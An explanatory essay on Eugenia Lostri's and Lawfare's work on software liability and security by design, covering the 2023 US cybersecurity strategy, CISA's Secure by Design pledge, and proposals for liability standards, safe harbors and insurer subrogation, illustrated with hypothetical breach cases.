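# Eugenia Lostri on Software Liability, Security by Design and AI Accountability

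## Lostri, the 2023 cybersecurity strategy and the question of who pays for insecure software

Eugenia Lostri is a lawyer who writes about cybersecurity policy, especially who should be held responsible for insecure software. According to her Lawfare biography, *Eugenia Lostri*, she holds a law degree from the Universidad Católica Argentina and a master's in international law from the Fletcher School. She worked for Argentina's Secretariat for Strategic Affairs and the city of Buenos Aires, and was an associate fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, before joining Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. At Lawfare she was a fellow in technology policy and law and later senior editor, and the site's *Masthead* now lists her as a contributing editor.

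Lostri's work on insecure software starts from a proposal the Biden administration made in March 2023. American software vendors had almost never had to pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care over security, and the administration wanted Congress to make them pay.

### The legal terms, with an example

Suppose a company sells appointment software to a dental clinic. Every copy ships with the same administrator password, and the program doesn't require the clinic to change it. An attacker logs in with that password and copies the patients' records. The clinic pays for investigators and for letters to its patients, loses some of them, and wants the vendor to cover the cost.

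Software liability is a legal duty on vendors to pay for harm of this kind. Most proposals base it on tort law, which lets one party sue another for causing harm. A government agency could also write security rules and penalise vendors that break them. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a January 2024 report from the Atlantic Council, explains that a tort claim requires actual harm, while a regulator can act on the bad practice alone. In the clinic's case, a regulator could act before any theft occurred.

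Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The clinic would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, fell short of that duty, and thereby caused the loss. The dispute would be over the standard of care, which is the level of precaution the law requires, and whether a reasonable vendor would have forced the clinic to choose a new password at installation. A vendor that took reasonable care is not negligent, even if its product has a security flaw.

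Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. The court asks whether the program was defective when the vendor sold it, rather than whether the company was careless. Lawyers often call this liability "strict" because the injured party need not prove carelessness. For design defects, though, it differs less from negligence than the word suggests, since many American courts ask whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable and safer design, which is similar to a negligence test. A shared password is easy to avoid when designing a program, so the clinic would have a decent argument on either theory.

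A safe harbor shields a vendor from some or all liability if it can show that it followed specified practices. Under a full safe harbor, a vendor that showed this would defeat the clinic's suit, even though the records had been stolen. DFRLab describes such a rule as a ceiling, because the law gives vendors no reason to do more than the listed practices. Legislators could also set a floor by listing bad practices that create a presumption of negligence, while leaving judges free to find fault with other conduct.

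### Why vendors have rarely paid

The clinic's case would probably fail because of the licence. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official who teaches law at George Washington University, said in a June 2023 Federalist Society debate, *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, that there is in practice "no liability at all" for software. Buyers accept a contract by clicking through it or tearing the shrink wrap on the box, and in that contract the manufacturer disclaims responsibility for the product and its operation. Vendors are protected mostly by these contracts, which they write themselves. The moderator, Robert Strayer, observed that no federal statute protects software developers in the way that Section 230 protects online platforms from suits over what their users post.

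That makes it easier to remove, at least in principle. Rosenzweig compared software to early twentieth-century cars, whose buyers bore the loss if a flaw injured them. Courts later refused to enforce the manufacturers' standard-form disclaimers, most famously in the New Jersey Supreme Court's 1960 decision in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*. Rosenzweig expects New Jersey or California to eventually change the rules for software if Congress does not act.

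Striking out the disclaimer would not be enough for the clinic, however. American courts generally do not allow a tort claim for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no other property was damaged. They reason that commercial parties should settle such risks by contract, and the clinic's contract is the licence it clicked through. Exceptions to this economic loss rule differ from state to state. The rule particularly affects software claims because so much of the damage is financial. DFRLab lists interrupted business, ransom payments, technical repair and the cost of notifying customers. It also cites a review by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of studies that put the median cost of an incident between $50,000 and $250,000 and the mean between $400,000 and $7 million. The gap suggests that a few very expensive incidents account for much of the total.

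The clinic's lawyers would also have to decide whether they are suing over a "product". Products liability grew up around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about software. A program inside a car's brakes is an easier case than a custom-built database or an online subscription, which look more like services. Scholars have not settled the matter either. DFRLab surveyed 123 writings on software liability, the earliest from 1967 and the latest from 2023, and saw little sign of consensus on whether claims should rest on negligence or on product theories. (It warns that its sample does not represent the whole literature.)

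Liability is also harder to assign because a third party carries out the attack. DFRLab asks whether a vendor should bear the same responsibility when a well-resourced state breaks in as when ordinary criminals do, and how to treat customers who never install the vendor's patches. These questions would matter little in the clinic's case, where anyone with the password could get in, but they would be central to a trial over a subtle flaw exploited by a skilled intruder.

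In *"Security by Design" in Practice* (2024), Lostri and Justin Sherman, who runs a Washington research firm, write that there is often "little to no market or regulatory consequence" for releasing unsafe products. They are right to qualify this. Jamil Jaffer, who directs the National Security Institute at George Mason University and argued against Rosenzweig in the Federalist Society debate, pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies under its power to police unfair and deceptive practices.

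Rosenzweig and Jaffer disagreed on economic grounds about whether vendors *should* pay. Rosenzweig compared insecurity to pollution, because a company spends on security to protect itself and ignores the losses that fall on everyone else in the network. Rosenzweig argued that the law should therefore place the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is almost never the consumer. Rosenzweig's example was Colonial Pipeline, the fuel company whose 2021 hack cut gasoline supplies to the East Coast for days. It had underinvested in security, Rosenzweig said, because it would not have to pay for the shortages others suffered.

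Jaffer replied that Colonial Pipeline is a user of software, so the example supports regulating large parts of the economy and is weak evidence about software makers. That seems right about Colonial Pipeline, but Rosenzweig also cited a CISA list of the ten most routinely exploited vulnerabilities, all dating from 2017 to 2020 and, Rosenzweig said, still unpatched. The list does not by itself show that vendors are at fault, because an old flaw can remain exploitable when customers never install a fix the vendor issued long ago. Buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, are better evidence, because programmers have known about them for decades and vendors still ship software that has them.

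Jaffer objected more broadly that liability would slow innovation and entrench large companies, which can absorb the cost while start-ups cannot. Jaffer added that software flaws, unlike faulty brakes, seldom kill anyone, though there are exceptions such as ransomware in hospitals. Rosenzweig answered that nearly every other American business has kept innovating under a duty of reasonable care. Neither offered a measurement of liability's effect on software companies in particular.

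### What the strategy proposed

Software liability was an old idea by 2023. The security technologist Bruce Schneier recalled in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that he had argued for it "since at least 2003", but politicians avoided it. Rosenzweig had called liability for bad code the third rail of cybersecurity policy ("Touch it and you die"). Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, used the same image in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* and later wrote a detailed liability proposal for Lawfare.

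The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, released on March 2, 2023, addressed who pays for insecure software. It argued that the market imposes too little cost on companies that sell vulnerable products, and often rewards them. It said too many vendors ship software with insecure default settings or known flaws, and those with a strong market position can "fully disclaim liability by contract". It proposed making vendors liable when they do not take "reasonable precautions" to keep their software secure.

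The administration undertook to work with Congress and industry on a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability and set higher standards of care for software in specific high-risk scenarios. It wanted responsibility to fall on those most able to prevent harm, not on end users or on the developer of an open-source component (code that anyone may reuse, usually for free) that a company builds into a commercial product. The White House accepted that even the most advanced security programs cannot prevent every vulnerability, so a flaw alone would not make a vendor liable. "Reasonable precautions" and "duty of care" are terms from negligence law, although the strategy did not commit to one legal theory.

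Alongside liability, the strategy proposed an "adaptable safe harbor framework" for companies that develop and maintain their software securely. The safe harbor would draw on existing best practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommendations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and would change as tools improved. The NIST recommendations cover preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. They include choosing secure default settings, so the clinic's vendor, which used one password for everybody, would struggle to claim that it had complied.

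A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office already required federal agencies to obtain statements from their software suppliers that they followed the secure development practices in NIST's framework. A safe harbor would have also let suppliers use their compliance with those practices as a defence in court.

A ban on *fully* disclaiming liability might still let a vendor cap damages at the price of the licence, which would leave the clinic with almost no remedy. The liability passage also left out the economic loss rule and the dispute over whether software is a product, and Congress would have had to deal with both. The strategy was a statement of policy, so it did not by itself give anyone a right to sue.

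On the day the strategy was released, Lostri and her fellow Lawfare editor Stephanie Pell published an overview, *The Biden-Harris Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (Lostri and Pell, 2023). They called the liability shift "a strong move" and possibly the most controversial part of the document. Because the shift needed Congress, they judged its implementation "far from certain", and they expected some opposition from industry, depending on how the safe harbor was designed. They were right to single out the safe harbor, since Jaffer, who opposed liability, said three months later that if Congress did impose it, exempting companies that meet set standards was the right approach.

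### The Lawfare project

The value of a safe harbor for companies that build software securely depends on how well it defines building securely. The term in use was "security by design", which meant building protection against attack into a product and its development process instead of adding it after release. CISA was promoting the idea as "secure by design", but it generally cannot compel vendors to adopt it.

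On August 28, 2023, Lawfare's editor in chief, Benjamin Wittes, and Rosenzweig announced a multiyear project on security by design. In *Announcing a New Lawfare Project on 'Security by Design'*, Wittes and Rosenzweig (2023) wrote that Microsoft issues a batch of security patches every month and nobody finds this remarkable, and asked readers to imagine having to bring in a car or dishwasher that often. They set the project four questions, each of which depends on the one before. Is there a useful working definition of security by design? Can anyone measure it in a way that others could reproduce and audit? How could its principles become standards that industry would accept, and which body should write them? How should government encourage or impose those standards, whether through liability, a safe harbor or something else?

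The project had no unified position on the last question. Lawfare published one paper arguing that products liability law could anchor the strategy's proposal, and another arguing that tort liability was the wrong approach and that greater openness about how vendors develop software would do more.

Lostri worked mainly on the question of definition. In February 2024 she published *Security by Design* (Hardy, Lostri and Sherman 2024), an annotated list of sources, with Sherman and Reganne Hardy, then a law student. The list is divided into government policy and development guidance, and its sources range from a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers to CISA's alerts of November 2023. They presented it as a snapshot and did not claim it was complete. It served as the literature review for the August 2024 paper, for which Lostri and Sherman also interviewed people at software companies,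 at CISA and at an open-source organisation that asked not to be named. They found broad agreement on what security by design means in general and much less on how to do it.

When Pell interviewed the pair about the paper that month, Lostri traced both the paper and the wider project back to the 2023 strategy. She said in *Eugenia Lostri and Justin Sherman on Security by Design in Practice* (Pell, Lostri and colleagues, 2024) that many of the big security incidents could have been avoided if the products had been better protected before release. She had begun the research sceptical that all the companies and officials now using the phrase "security by design" meant the same thing by it.

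Google funded the start of the project, and Lostri and Sherman interviewed Google experts, among others. Under Lawfare's policy, the company had no editorial control over the research. But Google is one of the vendors a liability law would cover, so it has an interest in how such a law would define secure development.

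## What "security by design" means in practice

Lostri and Sherman wanted to know how far industry and government agreed on the meanings of "security by design" and "security by default", which CISA treats as separate ideas. They thought the answer could affect companies' legal exposure, because Congress or a regulator might one day write these terms into a rule.

After reviewing the literature, Lostri and Sherman interviewed experts at six organisations before May 2024. They chose Google and Microsoft as major software vendors, and CISA because it was promoting security by design. The others were the security company CrowdStrike, the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric and the unnamed open-source organisation. Apple declined to take part. Lostri and Sherman asked all the experts similar questions about law, technology and policy, and they attribute the answers to organisations,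 not named individuals.

The sample is small and leans towards large organisations that already invest in security. It includes no start-ups or small vendors, so everything the paper reports about small companies comes from people who work elsewhere.

### Design and default

The idea is much older than CISA's campaign. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, traced it to a 1970 report by Willis Ware, who advised the US military on computer security. Ware recommended making security a design factor in computer systems. Hoofnagle discussed the report with Lostri and her co-host Kevin Frazier in the podcast *Chris Hoofnagle on the Theory, History, and Future of Cybersecurity* (2024). He said companies seemed to have forgotten such lessons and relearned them in the 2000s and 2010s.

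CISA published two versions of its definitions of "secure by design" and "secure by default" within about ten weeks. In February 2023 its director, Jen Easterly, and a senior colleague, Eric Goldstein, wrote that technology is secure by design when its makers build, test and maintain it to "significantly reduce the number of exploitable flaws" before it goes on sale. It is secure by default when it has strong security features at the time of purchase, "without additional costs". In April a CISA white paper defined secure by design as building products "in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" getting into devices, data and connected infrastructure. It described products that are secure by default as "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without additional charge".

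Lostri and Sherman call this a slight shift. For a lawyer it is somewhat larger, because the February version is about the number of flaws and the April version is about reasonableness, which courts also consider in negligence cases.

They could not find a clear difference between design and default in either version, and neither could the people they interviewed outside CISA. For example, a messaging app that ships with end-to-end encryption switched on, so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message, is secure by default because users get the protection from the start and pay nothing extra. It is also secure by design, because the developers decided to switch the encryption on while designing the app. One interviewee suggested that "default" might refer to the settings a user first sees. Sherman recalled in the Pell and colleagues interview that he replied by asking whether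 that wasn't "just security by design".

Sherman would drop the second term. Lostri said she was still "not fully clear" on the difference and thought it might depend on whether design ends before the company releases the product. If it does, "default" could describe what the user encounters afterwards. But on the whole she didn't think the term added much.

However, a product can be secure by design without being secure by default. If the same app shipped with its encryption switched off, or offered it only to paying subscribers, the developers would have built the protection in, but most users would still go without it. CISA mentions price in both of its definitions of "default" but in neither of its definitions of "design". The paper's comparison of the April definitions omits this difference because it paraphrases CISA's "without additional charge" as "without additional change", though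 Lostri described the condition correctly in the podcast. Price matters in practice to business customers because vendors can charge extra for security features such as activity logs. The term "default" is therefore still useful for describing what the customer receives and pays, even if it is not a separate way of building software.

### Agreement on principles, variety in practice

Lostri and Sherman found more agreement about "security by design" than they had expected. The interviewees saw it more as a process than as any particular technology, and thought it extended beyond engineering to a company's internal policies and lawyers. Several pointed to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and guidance from the International Organization for Standardization as descriptions of that process.

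Respondents' answers varied more when Lostri and Sherman asked how to put security by design into practice. Microsoft pointed to its Security Development Lifecycle, an in-house framework for building software securely. Google's experts talked about red teams, who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses, and fuzzing, which feeds a program random or faulty data to see whether it breaks. CrowdStrike wanted policymakers to think about stolen or misused login details, while Schneider Electric stressed standards for industrial systems. Google and CISA brought up formal methods, which use mathematics to design and analyse software.

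A company could do all of these things, so the answers differ mainly in their priorities. CISA officials said security is not binary, and one gave the example of a firm with the budget for only one company-wide measure. That firm might find that configuring its databases securely costs less than moving to a safer programming language. The shared principles don't establish which measure a careful vendor should take first, and a court applying a standard of care might have to decide.

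Interviewees at several companies worried that the word "design" could draw attention away from the rest of a product's life, including updates and retirement. Sherman gave the example of Windows XP, an operating system that Microsoft stopped issuing security fixes for. A company could design a program well and then abandon the people still using it. But many of the experts thought this concern was nitpicky when so many organisations understand so little about security. Lostri and Sherman took it more seriously and called it a "critical takeaway", though they conceded that the whole point of the phrase may be to focus money on the design phase.

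### Making the secure choice the easy one

A method that works for one team of twenty developers may not spread through a company of thousands. Lostri and Sherman call this the problem of scalability. They had thought of it mainly as copying good practice from team to team, but the companies told them that practices also have to carry over between very different products, and between office workers whose IT department sets up their software and consumers who set it up themselves. Some interviewees said security can feel like a "tax" that grows with the organisation.

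Their remedy was to take as many decisions as possible away from individual developers. A company can set up its programming tools to offer only memory-safe languages, which prevent a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch. That rules out most buffer overflows. Developers need formal approval to use any other language. The company can also supply pre-checked web page templates that protect against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a page to run in visitors' browsers. Google's experts described the general method as choosing "invariants", properties that must always hold, and then building tools that prevent developers from breaking them.

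This is the most useful part of the paper for anyone writing a standard, because an outsider could check whether the tool blocks the unsafe language. But each measure covers only some flaws. For example, a memory-safe language would not have fixed the dental clinic's shared password.

Google and CISA disagreed about whether small companies can afford security by design. Google's experts stressed that secure infrastructure is expensive and said most companies lack the resources to build it. They argued that bigger companies should carry most of the burden and "have no excuse not to be on the bleeding edge". CISA's officials doubted that security depends so much on size and said small firms could do plenty cheaply.

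Google and CISA seem to have been talking about different things. Almost no one can build infrastructure like Google's, but even a two-person firm can make its customers choose a password. Lostri and Sherman point out that small firms also have an advantage, since they may not have years of old, insecure code to repair. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Google sells cloud services to companies that can't build their own infrastructure, and CISA wanted as many vendors as possible to take part.

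### Why vendors don't do more

Lostri's explanation starts with customers' limited demand for security, which she told Pell was the point of broadest agreement in the interviews. A vendor that delays a release to make it safer may reach the market after its competitors and get no reward for the extra work. Many companies release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that early customers will accept, and add security later, if at all. Security also competes with qualities that customers notice sooner, such as ease of use and compatibility with older software. Lostri gave the example of people's irritation at having to type in yet another code from an authenticator app.

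She added that employers don't expect newly hired engineers to know much about security, and universities don't train them to think about it. The Schneider Electric interviewee considered training the most effective way to change engineers' habits. Vendors also rarely face consequences for releasing unsafe products, a problem that a liability law would address directly. Such a law might indirectly lead companies to train their engineers better, but customers would still dislike the authenticator.

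Four days before the paper came out, Lostri asked Hoofnagle whether this was "exclusively an economic problem" or whether technical, human and psychological factors played a part. He answered as a lawyer for start-ups, and almost entirely in economic terms. Small companies tend not to have a chief security officer, he said, and their founders aim to sell the company or list it on the stock market. As their lawyer, he has to tell them to comply with rules such as the EU's data protection law, but he knows that the prospect of becoming rich matters more to them than security. The buyer often fixes the problems later. Hoofnagle thought this "might be okay" for the sake of innovation, although it leaves many users exposed until then.

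If he is right, a new legal duty would not change start-ups much unless breaking it cost enough to lower the price a buyer would pay. His evidence is his own practice, and he said that others see the field differently.

In the Frazier and colleagues podcast, Hoofnagle also gave an example in which the market seemed to help. During a ransomware attack that hit car dealerships across America, both of the dealers he used kept working, which he attributed to competition. A pipeline company with no competitors, he said, could shut off service. Two dealerships are weak evidence, and like Colonial Pipeline, they use software rather than make it.

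The week after asking Hoofnagle a question, Lostri gave her own view to Pell. She said the problem is not purely technical, because market forces and engineers' education shape a company's culture, which affects whether people follow its security policies.

### Microsoft and corporate culture

Her main example was the intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online, the company's email service, in May and June 2023. Storm-0558, a group that investigators linked to Chinese espionage, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to verify logins, so the group could forge proof of identity. Together with a second flaw, the key gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account. The group read the mail of several organisations and hundreds of people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. When Pell and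 Lostri discussed the case in August 2024, Microsoft still had not explained publicly how the group got the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul. Microsoft publicly disputed that description. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in a leaked memo to put security ahead of other priorities, and its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged to a House committee that the company should have done better. Smith also described changes to how the company assesses and rewards staff, which Lostri took as a sign that there had been "room for improvement".

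Hoofnagle's account of small start-ups hoping for a buyer doesn't fit Microsoft well. Microsoft had plenty of security staff and the Security Development Lifecycle, the framework its own experts had offered Lostri and Sherman as a model of security by design. A written process is therefore fairly weak evidence that a company's products are secure, and Lostri and Sherman warn that practice may not match policy. However, the board judged Microsoft's culture after a disastrous breach, and other companies with similar habits may have been luckier.

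Microsoft later built its Secure Future Initiative around three principles: secure by design, secure by default and secure operations. Its experts had earlier been mildly sceptical about separating the first two. Lostri thought the change showed that companies were adopting CISA's vocabulary, even where she found it unhelpful.

### The missing measurements

Nobody in the interviews offered a measure of whether these practices reduce breaches, and Lostri and Sherman did not try to produce one. Their paper can show that security experts at a few organisations describe good practice in similar terms. Before giving legal protection to companies that follow it, a legislator would also want to know whether their customers suffer fewer attacks. Lostri and Sherman also left open whether the principles are substantial enough to become standards that regulators or courts could apply.

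*"Privacy by Design" Lessons for "Security by Design"* (Sherman, 2024) draws six lessons from decades of attempts to turn privacy principles into working technology and regulation.

According to *The Security by Design Project* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025), the Lawfare project had produced 19 papers and articles and three podcasts by mid-2025. That September, the same three writers drew conclusions from this work in *Security by Design in Perspective* (2025). They still listed developing metrics among the main challenges, two years after Wittes and Rosenzweig had asked for a reproducible measure. They also found standard-setting too focused on the United States and described several competing liability models, none of which had prevailed. They argued that securing software takes a mix of law, policy, technology and private innovation. They left for later research how best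 to design incentives and how much insecurity the public will tolerate.

The review also described security by design as having no "static, single end state", a passage quoted by Beard (2025) in *Lawfare project poses research questions to guide future secure by design work*. That is true, since attackers keep changing their methods, but it is also convenient for vendors, because it is harder to show that a product falls short of a changing standard. The review's lead author, Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi, is head of US federal civilian policy at Google, which funds Lawfare, though Lawfare's editors said they had handled the article independently.

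### CISA's pledge and what became of it

In May 2024, CISA tried to make the idea more concrete with its voluntary *Secure by Design Pledge*. Companies that sign it promise a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals. Four are to get more customers to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), reduce default passwords, cut down whole classes of flaws and make security patches easier to install. The other three are to publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws, keep accurate public records of vulnerabilities, and give customers the logs they need to detect an intrusion.

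The pledge's second goal is to reduce default passwords like the one in the dental clinic's software. CISA suggests giving each copy of a product its own random password, or making the installer create a strong one. But the pledge is not legally binding, and CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence", so a signatory that made no measurable progress would face no penalty. The pledge also covers only business software. That excludes consumer products such as the messaging app and the billions of connected household devices whose absence Lostri and Sherman noticed.

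The original plan was firmer, but Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that industry executives had resisted stronger commitments and complained that CISA was trying to regulate them. It published the report when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the programme, resigned. A third senior adviser, Jack Cable, had already left at the end of the Biden administration. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

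CISA still uses the Secure by Design name but has fewer people to do the work. Its *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267 companies, and its December 2025 bulletin, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, described Secure by Design as one of the agency's initiatives (CISA, 2025). When CISA released a new strategic plan in October 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* described the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts (Geller, 2026).

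CISA's August 2026 review of software vulnerabilities gives some idea of how much remains to be done. Help Net Security reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) that 41.5% of the flaws in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have appeared on an annual list of the worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. CISA blamed organisational culture and poor adoption of its principles, which is close to what Lostri had said about Microsoft. Help Net Security observed that the review did not explain why years of voluntary pledges had achieved so little.

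The figure can't show whether the pledge worked, because the catalogue mixes products from companies that signed and companies that didn't, and a single percentage gives no trend. Simple counts can also mislead. CISA warns in the pledge that a vendor's reported flaws may rise for a while as it gets better at finding and disclosing them. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, over several years and using the same rules for counting flaws.

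Lord and Zabierek are now working on the measurement problem outside government. On November 9, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) announced their nonprofit, which plans to measure the state of software security and change the incentives that shape it. They argue that AI tools are exposing flaws that have sat in commercial software for years, and that asking customers to install updates faster won't be enough to keep up. The institute launched with a documentary podcast about memory-safety flaws and a set of recommendations to NIST for making software makers responsible for accurate vulnerability records.

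## How a liability rule for software could work

The Biden administration wanted Congress to make software vendors liable, while CISA was writing principles for building secure software. In the Pell and colleagues interview of August 2024, Lostri connected the two, saying that adopting the principles would "help create at least a positive presumption against software liability".

Lostri did not develop the remark. In law, the other side can usually overturn a presumption with evidence, so it would protect a vendor less than a full safe harbor. Her "at least" allows for something stronger. Under either, a judge would have to decide whether a vendor had really adopted the principles, which is hard when the principles are general. Lostri told Pell that turning them into "actual articulable standards" was a question for future research.

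Such a standard would have to settle cases like Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log information. *Securing Open Source Software, with John Speed Meyers & Paul Gibert* (Lostri, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) discusses Log4Shell, a severe and easily exploited flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. The volunteers who maintain Log4j fixed the flaw quickly, but companies could go on shipping the old version in their own products.

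Suppose a vendor did that in 2023, more than a year after the fix. A freight company buys the program, an attacker gets in through Log4Shell, and the company loses two weeks of business. Today it would face the same obstacles as the dental clinic, the licence and the economic loss rule. If Congress removed those and created a presumption like Lostri's, the vendor would start with an advantage if it could show it practised security by design. The freight company would argue that a careful vendor doesn't ship a component with a well-known vulnerability. The success of that argument would depend on what the standard required vendors to do about outdated components.

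### Dempsey's three-part standard

Jim Dempsey had already proposed a standard in January 2024 in *Standards for Software Liability*, the first paper in the Lawfare project's series. He argued that every legal theory leads to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" Lostri also wrote for the project. Pell interviewed Dempsey about the paper in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024).

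One theory Dempsey considered was warranty, the implied promise that goods are fit to sell. It covers sales, while vendors mostly license their software, and a seller can cancel the promise with words such as "as is". Even if Congress banned those words, he said, nobody knows what "merchantable" software is. Negligence and products liability both depend on what is reasonable, and he thought courts would take decades to work that out for software, as they had for cars before federal safety standards. A jury also decides whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and how much to award without giving reasons, so other developers learn little from the verdict.

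Dempsey therefore wanted a floor, a list of product flaws that would make a vendor almost automatically liable for the harm they cause. He compared it to the rule that a lawnmower's blades must stop within three seconds. His examples of such flaws were default passwords, buffer overflows and path traversal, where an attacker manipulates directory names to reach files that should be off limits. The list might have two or three dozen entries, or perhaps a hundred. CISA would choose them, after public consultation, from 934 common weaknesses catalogued by MITRE, a federally funded research organisation. Dempsey didn't want to turn CISA into a regulator, so the injured customers, mostly businesses, would enforce the rule by suing.

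Developers had told him that no list could cover everything that goes wrong in software. For flaws not on the list, he borrowed the test for design defects from products liability law. A vendor that had avoided every listed flaw could still be liable if the customer showed that the vendor could have adopted a reasonable alternative at little extra cost, and that the product was unreasonably dangerous without it.

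The last part is a safe harbor for vendors that follow sound development practices. It would cover only hard-to-detect flaws above the floor. The practices might include fuzzing, automated code analysis and keeping a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components.

In the freight company's case, the vendor would be liable under the floor only if CISA had listed the type of coding error behind Log4Shell or had separately banned components with known flaws. Even if CISA had done neither, the freight company would have a strong claim under the design-defect test, because a safer alternative, the current version of Log4j, was free. The safe harbor wouldn't protect the vendor, since the flaw was easy to detect by 2023. But if the attack had come in November 2021, before the flaw became public, a vendor that had followed the listed practices would probably escape liability.

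Dempsey told Pell that a liability framework can't depend on the word "reasonable", but his own test for everything between the floor and the safe harbor depends on it. He admitted that courts would have to decide those cases one by one and saw "no way around that". In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) described Dempsey's proposal as sorting flaws into those a vendor should have found, those it couldn't reasonably have found and "the stuff in the middle". He thought Dempsey's examples from other industries showed that courts could handle the middle group.

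The safe harbor is also unfinished, so vendors who would rely on Lostri's presumption don't yet have a text to comply with. Dempsey considered NIST's Secure Software Development Framework too loose to serve as a safe harbor, because it lets developers define their own risks. A developer who "lowballs the risk environment", he said, can lowball the security measures too. He was more critical of CISA's guidance of October 2023, which recommends routine meetings with company executives. A vendor could hold such meetings every month and still ship the old version of Log4j. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi also questioned whether NIST could supply a "quick-fix solution" to software liability.

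### Judging the product or the company

Dempsey took the idea of starting with the product from Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham Law School. In an October 2023 article for the Lawfare project, *Who's Afraid of Products Liability?*, they argued that products liability is a better foundation than negligence for a federal law. One of the advantages they claimed was better incentives for security, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023).

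Dempsey told Pell that the approach is attractive because a court would judge the product itself and wouldn't need to know who made a decision or what the engineers wrote to each other about it. That matters to the freight company, which knows nothing about how the vendor works and would have to pay lawyers to find out.

The freight company would probably get the same result under either theory, because shipping a component more than a year after its flaw made headlines is hard to defend as careful. The results could differ if the vendor had shipped three days after the fix came out. In a negligence case, the vendor could argue that three days is a reasonable time to test a new version. A court applying products liability would ask whether a safer version was available when the vendor sold the program, and it was. The vendor could still argue about the cost of switching so quickly, so the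 court would have to consider what was reasonable under this theory too.

According to Dempsey, Trey Herr and colleagues at the Atlantic Council preferred negligence but acknowledged that someone would have to define the standard of care. Another Lawfare article offered a reason to prefer negligence, which is that the lawsuits reveal information about how developers work that is otherwise expensive to get. The emails that Sharma and Zipursky's approach makes irrelevant could therefore be useful to people outside the lawsuit. The same article warned that a vague standard might make some developers overcautious while others took less care and hoped to avoid liability.

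### Insurers as plaintiffs

Many businesses already insure themselves against cyberattacks, so the freight company's insurer might pay for its lost income within weeks. The vendor may also have insurance against claims over errors in its products. In *Software Liability and Insurance* (2024), Daniel Woods, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, warned that a liability law could fail if vendors passed the cost to their insurers and went on writing software as before. Woods proposed letting the customer's insurer recover its money from the vendor by taking over the customer's right to sue, which lawyers call subrogation.

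Insurers almost never sue software suppliers over a policyholder's losses from a cyberattack. In one case, the insurer Ace American sued Accellion, a supplier of file-transfer software, over a policyholder's $2 million ransom payment and $375,000 in expenses and legal fees. Accellion replied that its contract limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. The parties settled, and neither paid the other.

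Woods suggested three changes. Congress or the states would strike out contract terms that waive the insurer's right to sue. Courts would ignore insurance payments when setting damages, so that a vendor couldn't pay less because its customer was insured. The law would also set how the insurer and customer share an award. Woods leaned towards paying the insurer first when the customer is a company that has lost only money.

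Under these rules, the freight company would get its money quickly, and the vendor could still end up paying. Insurers can afford to fight a case to set a precedent. They also see claims from many companies, which may show that customers of a particular product suffer more attacks. Those claims would show only a correlation, but they are closer to a measure of security than anything Lostri and Sherman's interviewees offered.

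Woods accepts that his scheme can't work unless some liability law comes first. The insurer takes over whatever claim the customer has, so if the licence caps that claim at the price of the software, the insurer will recover very little. Woods is a researcher at Coalition, a start-up that sells cyber insurance, so his employer's industry would gain from the change.

### Objections and replies

Jeff Williams raised the best objection to Dempsey's floor. He had helped create a well-known list of the ten worst web security risks, which Dempsey had cited as a possible source for the floor. According to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article on the proposal, Williams thought it was not "anywhere near workable". He said every type of flaw includes some completely obvious instances and some insanely complex ones. A list of types would treat both alike, though he said it is hard to blame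 a developer for missing the complex ones.

Dempsey (2025) in effect replied in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, where he proposed asking whether the vendor could have used a technique that eliminates the whole class of flaw. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping user input separate from the command, however complicated the rest of the program is. Dempsey reported that Google had nearly eliminated the problem in software built this way.

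The reply is weaker for buffer overflows, which Dempsey had included in his floor in 2024. Memory-safe languages prevent most of them, but he acknowledged that even Google has hundreds of millions of lines of older code in active use and that rewriting it all is impractical. He suggested partial measures, such as confining risky code so that a flaw in it can't do wider damage, and said the right answer may be "very context dependent". That sounds much more like his design-defect test than an automatic rule, so the floor may have to cover less than he first hoped.

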